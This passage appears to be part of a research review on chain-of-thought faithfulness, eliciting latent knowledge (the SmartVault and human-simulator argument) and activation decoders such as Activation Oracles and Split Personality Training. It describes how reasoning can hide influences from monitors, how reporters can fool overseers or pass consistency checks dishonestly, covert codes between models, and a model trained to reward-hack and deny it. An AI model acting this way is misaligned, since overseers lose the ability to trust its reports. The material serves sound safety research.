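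ProFIL rewards correct answers that have a low probe score. The model can affect the frozen copy only through the text it writes, but it could still learn to lower the score without changing the behaviour the probe is meant to detect, so Parekh and Goyal ran several checks. When they repeated the forced-answer test on programming attempts from the trained models, the probe still separated the two kinds of attempt perfectly. A GPT-4.1 judge that never saw the probe's scores rated 73% of ProFIL's programming attempts as faithful, compared with 49% after ordinary training. Using a length penalty instead of the probe made the programming attempts shorter but raised the flagged share to 37.4%.

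These checks suggest that ProFIL reduces repetition. They provide little evidence about whether the remaining reasoning caused the answer, and Parekh and Goyal acknowledge that forced answering cannot show this. They did not plant hints or edit the reasoning. If a model copied an answer from a hint, wrote one plausible sentence and stopped, its reasoning would contain no theater by their definition. The judge saw only the text, so its rating also depends on how the reasoning reads.

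The labels might also discourage useful checks. They mark a step as theater if the correct answer was already available, but checking is useful because the first answer might be wrong. ProFIL penalizes a check that confirms a right answer but preserves one that corrects a wrong answer, because the correct answer then comes later. Final programming accuracy fell by about 4 problems out of 131, which is too small a drop to show that the labels discouraged useful checks.

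### Training on one test and measuring the others

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether gains on one test of faithfulness carry over to others. Its framework, FaithMATE, samples several pieces of reasoning for each question and scores them on one test. It then trains the model to imitate the highest-scoring piece, or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. The experiments used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on science facts and one on logic.

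Four of the tests change the reasoning by cutting it short, adding a mistake, replacing it with meaningless filler or paraphrasing its first part. The score is the fall in the probability of the model's original answer. A large fall counts as faithful in the first three tests, but paraphrasing should not change the answer, so its ideal score is 0. Another test alters the model's weights to remove the knowledge used in one step of the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes.

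Results for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions show how uneven the transfer can be:

| Training | Cut short | Mistake added | Filler | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| To score well when a mistake is added | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |

The score on the test used for training nearly doubled, the scores on two others barely changed, and the paraphrasing score moved further from 0. Across all models and both training methods, training on one of these four tests improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on the science questions and 51 of 72 on the logic questions. Training on added mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 comparisons.

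Gains transferred more reliably when the model was trained to score well on the test that removes knowledge from the weights. This training improved scores on the tests based on the written reasoning in 24 of 30 comparisons on the science questions and 23 of 25 on the logic questions. But most of the gains were small. Training the model to prefer the best reasoning to the worst raised scores by an average of 0.020, and training it to imitate the best raised them by 0.013.

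Of the three approaches, FaithMATE comes closest to rewarding causal dependence, because it selects reasoning by what happens when researchers interfere with it. But it trains the model to write text like the selected reasoning, so the model may learn features that tend to go with a high score. The score also penalizes a model that notices and corrects a planted mistake, because keeping the original answer counts as unfaithful. Jia and Mu found that a model trained specifically for reasoning carried planted errors through less often, so it would be marked down for what may be a useful skill.

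Sun and colleagues left out hint tests because the results depend heavily on how one decides whether a model has acknowledged the hint. Their findings therefore don't show whether making an answer more sensitive to its reasoning also makes the model disclose more of what influenced it. CoT Gradient improved both in Jia and colleagues' experiments, but other methods may not.

### Informative without being complete

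A model's written reasoning can be useful to an overseer even if it leaves things out. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) concludes from its experiments that the reasoning might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, considers full faithfulness a very high bar. It compares the reasoning to a scratchpad that helps a model with tasks requiring memory or planning, so researchers can learn from how the model uses it.

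This reply is strongest when the model cannot do the task without writing. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of Chen and colleagues' paper, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, points out that following a hint takes almost no reasoning, so a model can easily do it without mentioning the hint. The commenter is more hopeful about tasks with many dependent steps. For example, a model might have to plan a complicated deception in writing. Bürger and colleagues report that Emmons and colleagues (2025) found almost perfect monitorability in tests where the reasoning was necessary.

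But the reasoning may be necessary for the answer without being necessary for the influence that a monitor wants to detect. Bürger and colleagues demonstrate this with difficult prediction tasks, including the diagnosis of thyroid disease. They remove one fact about a patient, such as the patient's sex, and measure how often the model still reaches the same diagnosis. Let p₁ be the rate of correct answers with the fact and p₀ the rate without it. When the fact helps, the share of correct answers that it must have influenced is at least

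R = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

Suppose a model is right in 50 of 100 attempts when the prompt gives the patient's sex and in 40 of 100 when it doesn't. At least 10 of the 50 correct answers depended on that fact, so R is 0.2. If only 1 of the 50 says that sex affected the diagnosis, the rate of disclosure is 0.02. Dividing this by R gives a monitorability score of 0.1 out of a maximum of 1. The calculation doesn't identify which answers the fact influenced, but it shows that most of them didn't mention it.

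Bürger and colleagues looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without reasoning, to make sure that the reasoning was necessary. On a medical diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers in these cases, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. These influences almost never appeared in the reasoning. The model could not have chosen its answer first and justified it afterwards, because it could not reach the answer without reasoning.

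Bürger and colleagues suggest that a model may need to write out one part of a task, such as converting laboratory values into familiar units, but account for the patient's sex separately in a single pass through its layers. An influence can also be spread thinly over many steps that are each mainly about something else. They expect reasoning to become monitorable when the influence itself needs many consecutive steps. They have not tested this, but it would explain why Emmons and colleagues got better results.

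It also helps explain why reasoning on harder tasks looks better on some tests than on others. Boppana and colleagues found that reasoning tracked the formation of the answer more closely on harder questions, but Xiong and colleagues found that hint use was less monitorable on them. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model that cannot solve the problem may fall back on the hint without making this clear in its reasoning. A model depends more on its reasoning to solve a harder question, but it can copy a hint just as easily.

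The same distinction applies to an agent in the cup game. If the agent relies on written notes to remember that cups 1 and 3 are empty, the notes must record which cups remain. But they need not show that the agent chose cup 4 over cup 2 because it favours the last cup on any list.

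## Why a reporter trained on human answers may not say what the model knows

Developers can train a reporter to answer questions from a model's internal computation instead of relying on what the model writes as it reasons. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of training an honest reporter eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Latent knowledge is what the model knows but the people asking cannot observe for themselves. Training an honest reporter is hard because people can only grade answers they can check, and a reporter can get those right by predicting what people will say.

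### The vault and the diamond

The argument uses an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. A camera films the diamond, and an AI system operates the building's many devices for stopping thieves, which are too complicated for people to operate. The system's predictor uses the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. A search procedure tries many sequences and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people.

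Some plans produce a video that looks fine even though the outcome is bad. A robber might put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, then steal the real one. To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond, the predictor must have somehow represented the screen. If people could access that information, they would reject the plan.

Christiano and colleagues therefore add the reporter to the predictor as a second head. The reporter shares the computation that predicts what will happen and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" It resembles the belief head of a game-playing agent, except that people rather than a simulator provide the labels.

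During training, a weaker AI operates the vault, and any tampering is clumsy enough for people to notice. People watch the video, look at the actions and answer the question, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. The hope is that the reporter will also be right about plans people cannot follow. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible because the predictor has already worked out the situation, and the most natural way to answer may be to translate its conclusions into words.

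### Two ways to compute an answer

To see what else training might produce, they assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities for each variable given the variables that point to it. Once some variables are observed, the net determines the probabilities of the others.

The two nets can describe the same room with different variables. The predictor's net might have one variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The human's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

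Suppose the robber uses a flawless screen. A direct translator would answer the question about the diamond as follows:

1. It reads the predictor's conclusions about what occupies each point in space.
2. It finds the points that contain diamond and checks which human category they fall into.
3. It sets the human variable to "in a robber's pack" and answers "no".

A human simulator takes a different route:

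1. It reads only the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted rest of the video.
2. It runs the human net on them to work out what a person would believe.
3. It answers from that belief.

Suppose the person gives theft a 1% chance and thinks the camera would still show a diamond after one theft in 100. If the video shows a diamond, the person's probability that the diamond is in the vault is 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01), or 99.99%, so the human simulator answers "yes". A search for plans that get a "yes" from this reporter will favour plans that fool people.

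Christiano and colleagues don't define what it means for the predictor to "know" about the theft, but they give signs that together make a strong case that it does. The question should concern something real with observable effects, and the model should be able to predict how people use the relevant words. Some feature of the model's computation should also track the fact, and this tracking should improve the model's predictions. That last sign is close to the definition of an operative belief, with a prediction in place of an action. An honest reporter would therefore convey information that the model uses, which a successful probe doesn't guarantee.

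### A tie that mistakes can break

The table gives each reporter a loss of 1 when its answer differs from the label and 0 when it matches.

| What happens | Is the diamond there? | Human label | Direct translator's loss | Human simulator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| A robber carries it out in full view | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| A robber uses a screen that visibly slips | No | No | 0 | 0 |
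| A robber uses a flawless screen | No | Yes | 1 | 0 |

If all 1,000 training examples come from the first three rows, both reporters have an average loss of 0, so training on the labels does not favor either. If the training set includes ten examples of the flawless screen, the direct translator's average loss rises to 0.01 because its correct answers contradict the labels, while the human simulator's stays at 0.

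Labelling mistakes favour a human simulator only when they follow from what the labeller could see, because the simulator can reproduce those mistakes. Neither the simulator nor a reporter that says what the model knows can predict a random error, such as a tired labeller pressing the wrong key, so random errors raise the loss of both equally.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves general versions of both results. It uses the term "evaluation simulator" because the grader need not be a person. If the grader makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator. Even if the grader makes no mistakes during training, a method that is indifferent between equally successful agents may still produce an evaluation simulator, as long as the grader would make mistakes in some situation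 outside training. In one of the paper's examples, a model learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned to predict the engineer, and the difference appears only with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

The title overstates the second theorem, which shows only that training may produce a simulator and covers only methods with no preference among agents that score equally well. Real training has such preferences, for example for simpler solutions. The theorem does establish that the score alone cannot select the honest agent, so something else about the training has to.

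Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic about reducing labelling mistakes, though if an honest reporter takes 10,000 examples to train, the error rate has to be well below 1 in 10,000. Developers could penalize an answer only when it is clearly worse than an alternative, train another model to point out how a label might be wrong, and recheck the few examples that most affect the reporter. They consider it a harder problem that an honest reporter and one that predicts human answers can fit the training data equally well, because this can happen even when every label is right.

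### Why shared computation does not settle it

A reporter attached to the predictor may not use everything the predictor has worked out. The predictor also computes the predicted video, and a human simulator needs little else from it. The predictor's information about the screen can therefore sit unused in the shared layers, just as an accurate belief about the cups can sit in a layer that the policy does not use. Once the reporter matches every label, its loss is zero, so training on those labels will not make it switch from the video to the information about the screen.

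Sharing might even help the human simulator, because a predictor trained on scenes with people in them has to learn how people think and talk, and the reporter could reuse that knowledge to predict their answers. But Christiano and colleagues do not treat this reuse as the main problem. If developers blocked it, the reporter could still learn its own model of people, which might be simpler than an honest translation.

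### Harder training questions

The tie exists because people judge the training cases correctly, so an obvious remedy is to add cases that would fool an observer but where someone else knows the truth. A person could operate the vault, try to deceive colleagues who are watching, and then supply the correct labels.

Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws and the operator exploits flaw 9. An observer who thinks to check only flaws 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe, so a reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong. A reporter can still get it right by simulating a more thorough observer who checks all 100 flaws. But it fails later, when the AI uses a trick outside human understanding, such as corrupting the computer's memory through an obscure property of transistors, which no human operator would have planned during training.

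By teaching people more about the world, AI assistants could help them plan and recognize more sophisticated attacks. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network may discover useful patterns far more easily than people can come to understand them, even with help. For example, a powerful protein-folding model might cost much less to train than one that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. They want a method that adds little to the cost of building an AI, since developers would otherwise have a reason to skip it. Within that budget, the reporter could simulate people who are as well informed as the assistants can make them, and the AI might still know things that those people do not.

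A more speculative proposal, imitative generalization, searches directly for the changes to people's model of the world that would let them predict the videos best. But the model that predicts best may have no variable for "diamond", so people who adopted it could predict every pixel and still be unable to say where the diamond is.

Other proposals came from a contest in early 2022, run by the Alignment Research Center, which also produced the 2021 report. It received 197 entries and awarded 32 prizes, for ideas that known counterexamples did not rule out. *ELK prize results* describes the contest and gives new counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

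One such family trains the reporter on the judgments of increasingly careful evaluators, in the hope that it will extrapolate from them to the truth. The reporter might instead simulate an evaluator somewhat better than the best one in training, whom a good enough trick could still fool. Developers can prevent this by giving the reporter the evaluator's level of care in each example, which forces it to learn how judgments change with care. They would then have to ask for a level of care that never occurred in training, and the reporter would have to guess what process could have produced a judgment that careful.

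*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies a version of this idea to language models. It trains a model under oversight of varying quality, then aims to draw on the model's knowledge of an ideal evaluator when people use it. The same worry applies, because none of the oversight in training is as good as the ideal evaluator's.

### Penalties on size and computation time

If the labels cannot distinguish the two reporters, a penalty on complexity might still favour the direct translator. The translator only needs a mapping from the predictor's variables to human concepts, whereas a human simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world. The penalty would favour the translator as long as the mapping is smaller than that model.

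Christiano and colleagues use the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules, to show how the dictionary can become the larger one. The predictor models every cell. The people see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of a few kinds of object. They might know that one kind moves diagonally at a steady speed. The human simulator has to store that rule, while the direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up the object. The dictionary entry is short for a pattern of five cells and enormous for a pattern of a million, but the human rule hardly changes.

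A penalty on computation time relies on a similar contrast. The simulator has to run the human net's reasoning to answer even a simple question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred. But if the predictor's net has 10¹³ variables, looking up the answer may mean combining many of them, which could take longer than running the much smaller human net. The researchers are more hopeful about this penalty than about one on complexity. Questions that require difficult inferences would slow the simulator down, so the penalty would favor the translator if it could still answer them quickly. Some hard questions would not help. For example, both reporters might be unable to decode an encrypted message.

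Developers could also reward the reporter for answering early in the predictor's computation. The predictor works out the final video last, so a reporter that waits for the video should be slower than one that looks for the diamond. This approach can fail if a careful robber, who will steal the diamond only if nobody can tell, first rigs the camera to show it whatever happens. Once he has rigged the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, so a reporter rewarded for speed can answer "yes" before it is settled whether he will take it.

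All of these counterexamples require honest translation to need a larger reporter or more computation time than predicting people's answers. For a small predictor whose variables resemble human concepts, the same penalties might favour the honest reporter. The argument does not establish how close a real model comes to either case.

### Checking whether the answers fit together

A human simulator judges each video separately, so its answers may look odd when people compare them across many cases. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which a vault has a 1% chance of stopping a robber from taking a diamond. Some action sequences repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory, and the predictor has learned that this gives a 49% chance of tampering that makes the diamond look safe. People notice the memory access but don't know what it does, so they put the chance at 1%.

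If tampering and a successful defence are independent, the two reporters give these answers on average:

| Reporter | Tampering | Successful defence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.49% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.25% |

The translator passes on the predictor's probabilities. The simulator starts from the predicted videos, about half of which show the diamond. A person who sees such a video thinks that tampering and a successful defence are equally likely explanations, which gives about 25% for each. But the person rarely believes that both happened, because either one is enough to explain the video. Two independent events with a 25% chance each would coincide about 6% of the time, so 0.25% is suspiciously low. (Christiano and colleagues put this figure at 0.5%, which is the share among videos that show the diamond.)

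Developers could penalize such patterns, but a dishonest reporter might then look for the patterns that people would find suspicious and adjust its answers to hide them. It would need information about where people's beliefs are wrong, which it might get from a model only twice the size of the human net, using a small fraction of the computation that honest translation requires. Christiano and colleagues describe this counterexample as far from conclusive, and think it possible that some consistency check would make honesty the strategy that takes less computation.

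One prize-winning proposal resembles the experiments that edit a model's activations to test whether a belief drives an action. Developers find the smallest change to the predictor's state that alters one of the reporter's answers, rerun the later parts of the predictor's computation, and check whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. If the changed answer is that the diamond is gone, the reporter should also answer that the pedestal is empty.

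The Alignment Research Center describes a reporter that would pass this test dishonestly. The reporter monitors one part of the predictor as a signal. While the signal looks normal, it simulates a person watching the video. If someone has edited the signal, the reporter treats the edit as a coded description of a hypothetical case and simulates what a person would say about that case. The test selects the smallest effective edit, which is the one that changes the signal, and the reporter's answers are all consistent with each other. An edit can therefore change a report sensibly without changing the information the predictor uses to make predictions.

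### Rewarding sensitivity or usefulness

When a real diamond and a flawless picture of one produce the same video, a human simulator gives the same answers in both cases, while a direct translator's answers differ. Developers can't exploit this difference by rewarding a reporter whose answers are sensitive to the predictor's internal state, because a reporter can use that state as a source of random numbers. It makes up a story that fits the video, and small differences in the state determine which story it tells. Its answers then vary enough to earn the reward without indicating whether the diamond is real.

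Several contestants proposed rewarding a reporter when its answers help a second AI, for instance to guess the predictor's activations, because true stories should be more useful than random ones. But the two systems could develop a code in which the reporter varies its phrasing to pass information, much as the order of the cups in a belief line could signal to a policy which cup to choose.

Developers could block the simplest codes by limiting the reporter to short answers and checking that the answers agree with one another. The reporter could still hide information in details that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Developers could leave out such remote questions, but in a case of possible tampering, whether anyone tampered is itself a detail that they can't check from the video. The Alignment Research Center awarded prizes to proposals that could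 be defeated only in this way, because the counterexample also assumes that the reporter can encode the information efficiently in a believable story.

Asking for answers useful to a person works even less well. A human simulator has access to the predicted video and can describe a world in which that video is exactly what a person would expect. This false description may help the person predict the video better than the truth would.

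### How much the counterexamples prove

Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they find one coherent case in which it fails, however unlikely. They want methods that will keep working as AI systems surpass people, because a method that works on current systems might fail soon afterwards with little warning. A counterexample shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail, and the researchers allow that training on easy questions might be enough. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that there is a solution that works in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

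Without such a solution, they would train many reporters in different ways and treat a plan as dangerous if any one of them reported tampering. A human simulator reports that all is well whenever people would be fooled, so a lone warning is more likely to come from an honest reporter. The approach needs only one reporter to be honest about the danger, but it stops working if developers reward reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with each other.

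Some critics object that the argument is too much about which reporters would score well and too little about how training works. Training strengthens the computations that led to rewarded answers, rather than listing every possible reporter and choosing among the best. In reinforcement learning with rare rewards, many updates depend more directly on the model's estimates of future reward than on the reward itself. If the network already has an easy route from its representation of the diamond to its words, rewards that are usually correct might strengthen that route, and a few mistaken ones would not necessarily undo it.

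This is a good reply to the claim that honesty requires a perfect reward, but it does not show that training would strengthen the model's tendency to report what it knows. A model that has learned to predict human writing can also easily predict what a person would say, and correct labels reward both strategies.

A related hope is that a reporter that starts honest will stay honest because each update is small. One contest proposal would train a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors and penalize large changes from one reporter to the next. The Alignment Research Center replies that a predictor may acquire a completely new way of modelling the world alongside its old one. An honest reporter would then have to learn a second way of translating what the predictor knows into human terms, and predicting human answers might be simpler wherever the predictor uses the new model.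 The reporter could end up honest about only some of what the predictor knows. Experiments on trained reporters are needed to find out which outcome is typical.

### Whether there is a correct translation

Reporters other than the direct translator and the human simulator can also fit the training labels. Suppose that in every training case, the vault's alarm is silent exactly when the diamond is in place. A reporter could then use the predictor's variable for the alarm to answer questions about the diamond. It would match every label without predicting what people would answer or translating correctly. More varied examples would rule out this mistake, but there are many ways to match words to internal variables, and a finite set of labels will usually be consistent with several of them.

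The problem is deeper if nothing in the predictor corresponds neatly to a human concept, because there may then be no single way to express what the model believes in English. Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot say precisely what a correct translation should do, or even why one should exist. Friedl and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables.

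Vague concepts limit what people can hope to learn from a reporter, so the goal is to get answers only to clear questions. If people who think that miasma, or bad air, causes influenza asked an AI that understands viruses whether miasma was present at a party where ten guests fell ill, it is unclear what an honest answer would be. The question of whether a diamond is still in a room after someone has carried it away and left a picture in its place has a much clearer answer, whatever variables the predictor uses. But the problem remains even for clear questions. In the Game of Life example, each human object corresponds to a definite pattern of cells, so the correct dictionary exists, yet simple penalties can still favour the human simulator.

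### What follows for rewarding stated beliefs

The argument applies to any belief reward whose grader sees less than the model. Let B(g) be what the grader concludes from g, the information it sees. If the reward measures how well the stated belief agrees with B(g), the statement that earns the most reward is the model's best prediction of B(g). This prediction earns the same reward as an honest statement when it matches the model's own belief, and more when the two differ in a predictable way.

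In the cup game, suppose the grader watches through a camera and the agent's arm blocks the view when it lifts cup 3. The agent has seen that the red cylinder is not under cup 1 or cup 3, but the grader has ruled out only cup 1. If a line earns 1 for matching the grader's list and 0 otherwise, "cups 2, 4" earns 0 and "cups 2, 3, 4" earns 1. Training then rewards the agent for listing a cup it has already ruled out. If the agent still chooses its moves based on what it saw, the reward has made its stated belief differ from its operative belief.

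A strictly proper scoring rule would not fix this, because it rewards an honest forecast of the answer the grader will record. Showing the grader everything the agent sees may not be enough either. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that sends its laser measurements to a person. Both have the same data, but only the drone can work out the shapes of objects from it.

If the grader knows the true state, the label for the flawless screen becomes "no". With ten such examples in 1,000, the human simulator's average loss is 0.01 and the direct translator's is 0, so the reward now favours the honest reporter. A model that honestly reports a mistaken belief still loses reward, so rewarding truth differs slightly from rewarding honesty. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, the two coincide for an agent that is capable enough and has enough information, because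 its best guesses are always correct. For a less certain agent, the reward should be a strictly proper score.

This advantage exists only where the grader has the true label and people would have been fooled. A simulator that computes the supported belief provides such labels for a game, but a model might learn to report honestly in simulated worlds and predict human answers elsewhere. The Alignment Research Center raises this doubt about training in simulation and adds that it is currently too difficult to build simulations close enough to the real world. Christiano and colleagues likewise conclude that true labels would help the direct translator but would not guarantee that training finds it.

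The search chooses plans by how their predicted videos look, so it would choose the plan with the robber's screen even if an honest reporter's answers showed that the diamond was gone. People have to make the vault's actions depend on those answers, either by rejecting the plan themselves or by including the answers in the score used to choose plans.

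## Training a reporter to read the model's internal state

Researchers have now trained reporters for real language models, so experiments can show whether a reporter translates the model's internal state or infers an answer from the text. For most of these reporters, developers leave the acting model unchanged, record its activations as it runs, and train a second component to answer questions about them. This component is usually a copy of the same language model with an adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights.

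Freezing the acting model prevents one form of decoupling, in which the actor develops a separate record of the world for the reporter to read. The reporter has only the information that the actor computes anyway. This protection ends if developers later reward the actor for favourable reports. Freezing also means that training the reporter can't improve the actor's beliefs or actions.

A reporter can also be accurate without reading the agent's beliefs, because activations carry much of the text that produced them. In the cup game, it could recover the record of lifts from the activations and work out "cups 2, 4" whatever the agent believed. Researchers call this text inversion. A reporter that works this way acts as a human simulator when the text is misleading. A reporter might also answer from its own general knowledge. The basic control is a reader that gets the transcript but no activations.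 If that reader does equally well, the reporter's accuracy is not evidence that it reads the agent's beliefs.

### Early probes for truth

The first reporters of this kind were simple probes. Burns and colleagues (2022) looked for a direction in the activations that behaves like truth, without labelling any statement true or false. Their probe assigns one probability to a statement and another to its negation, and training pushes the two to add up to 1 and to be far from one half. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites this work as evidence that models often hold relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. But a probe could pass the same test by tracking what a typical reader would believe instead of what is true, because that belief also reverses when the statement is negated.

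Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied models that gave systematically wrong answers. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) note in *Split Personality Training* that linear probes could still recover the correct answers from the activations. But a probe finds only one variable at a time, and later work aimed to train reporters that can answer any question in words.

### Decoders that answer questions

Pan and colleagues introduced one such method, LatentQA, in 2024. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes each LatentQA training example as an activation, a question and an answer. The activation comes from a model whose prompt gives it a particular trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the question might be about the model's tone. Another language model writes the prompt, the question and the answer. The answers are reliable because the prompt sets the trait, but anyone who can read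 the prompt can answer the question.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, added two other kinds of training example. One asks yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. The other asks the decoder to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it receives. The full set has about a million examples. The decoder's prompt contains placeholder tokens, and at each one the researchers add an activation v from the target model to the decoder's own activation h, scaled to the same length:

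h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v ÷ ‖v‖

The decoders were trained only on activations from the original models, then tested on versions that had learned secrets through fine-tuning. In one test, 20 models played Taboo, giving clues to a secret word without saying it. The decoders named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examines a model's internals. In another, they identified a hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of this kind. On one of the three kinds of secret, a method that used only prompts and outputs did better than the decoders.

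The Taboo result is good evidence that the decoder recovered information that isn't in the transcript, since the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. The hidden-instruction result is weaker evidence because the instruction was in the prompt in base64, a standard encoding that a reader could decode.

### Comparing decoders with a reader of the text

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran the transcript-only control on questions from earlier studies, such as the currency of a country named in the text. A LatentQA decoder reading Llama 3.1 8B's activations was right 64% of the time, as was the same language model given only the text and the question. With Ministral 8B, the model given only the text was right 68% of the time, compared with 61% for the decoder.

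They also trained a model to rebuild the input text from the activations. On most kinds of question, answering from the rebuilt text worked about as well as using the decoder, so a decoder could succeed just by recovering the input text.

The researchers then trained a target model on facts about invented people, so the decoder could get these facts only from the target's activations. The decoder scored 0% on all six attributes. The researchers also did the reverse, training the decoder on such facts but not the target. The decoder then gave the answer it had been trained on 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Guessing explains part of this, because each attribute had at most ten values, but the higher figures suggest that the decoder answered from its own training.

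Despite the zeros, decoders may sometimes be able to read a fact that only the target has learned. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with invented people but real foods and sports. Their decoders were right about 14% of the time for models with public weights, compared with about 5% without decoder training. The target models often failed when the researchers rephrased a question as yes-or-no, so their activations may not have represented these facts robustly.

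### Newer decoders

A decoder may learn only to rebuild the text if that is enough to answer its training questions. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues therefore had a language model split a chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026). The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. With these questions and several smaller changes, the decoder's score on the researchers' own benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

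Bauer and colleagues also compared a decoder with a text reader on one task, explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The decoder, the original Activation Oracle, scored 2.10 out of 5 when it received the last 50 activations, which beat Qwen3-8B reading the full text. With only the last activation, it scored 1.26. Qwen3-8B had no training on such questions, so the comparison may overstate the decoder's advantage. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings people can learn the same thing by reading the chain of thought.

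*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses text inversion itself as the method. One model rebuilds the source text from a single activation, and another answers questions using only the rebuilt text. On questions about the source text, this scored 0.61 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.48 for LatentQA and 0.42 for Activation Oracles. People can inspect the rebuilt text, which makes errors easier to trace. But the test measures how well the method recovers what the model read, which anyone with the transcript already knows.

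Natural language autoencoders are trained without questions or answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. The first model gets a higher reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. This removes the incentive to match a person's answers, although both models are first trained on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from the text alone. The finished autoencoders recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

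A description can support good reconstruction without being true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B in which the initial summaries were deliberately false. The resulting autoencoder eventually recovered 68% of the variation, compared with 70% for a normal one. A language model judged only 0.7% of the first autoencoder's claims plausible, and only 7.6% of the normal one's. The false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have carried much of the information. As with the reconstruction reward that Lidayan and colleagues used for written beliefs, the words need only work as a code between two models. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a hidden code in their autoencoders, since paraphrasing or translating the descriptions barely affected reconstruction.

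They also tested whether a description captured something the model acted on. Claude Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and it usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the autoencoder's description, converted the edit into a change in activations, and applied that change to the model. The model then gave odd answers more often than it did after a random change. Few studies of reporters include an intervention like this, which provides evidence about the belief the model acts on as well as the one that can be decoded from its activations.

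A decoder can also learn to leave information out. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained decoders on activations from Taboo models, which are trained to give clues about a secret word. They expected the decoders to become specialists. The table shows how often different decoders named the secret word.

| Source of the decoder's training activations | Secret word named |
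|---|---|
| Original model, without a secret | 94% |
| Taboo model with a different word | 71% |
| Taboo model with the same word | 35% |

A probe could still find the word inside the decoders that failed to name it. Removing the adapter from some of their middle layers made the word more likely again. The word had been present throughout training but was probably never a useful answer, so the decoders may have learned to ignore it.

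### Split Personality Training

Dietz and colleagues turn the acting model into its own reporter. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers the user with the adapter switched off.
2. The developers add a special token and an instruction to review the answer for a particular kind of fault.
3. With the adapter switched on, the model writes a review that ends in "pass" or "fail".
4. The developers delete the review before the conversation continues.

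The adapter therefore cannot affect the model's answers. To train it, the researchers needed reviews that contained more than an outside reader could infer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote two system prompts for each task, one neutral and one designed to induce a fault. It then reviewed each answer with information about which prompt had produced it. The data covered 11 kinds of fault, including sycophancy, fabricated statistics and reward hacking.

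The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to exploit fictional biases in its reward model and to deny doing so. One bias favours answers that give countries' populations in brackets. The adapter's training data contained none of these biases. It came from either an ordinary Llama or the deceptive model, and the researchers left all topics related to reward hacking out of the deceptive model's data.

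| Reviewer | Biased answers caught | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive model, no adapter | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama, no adapter | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Adapter, ordinary Llama's data | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Adapter, deceptive model's data | 96.3% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| Masked adapter, ordinary Llama's data | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |
| Masked adapter, deceptive model's data | 96.6% | 78.0% | 87.3% |

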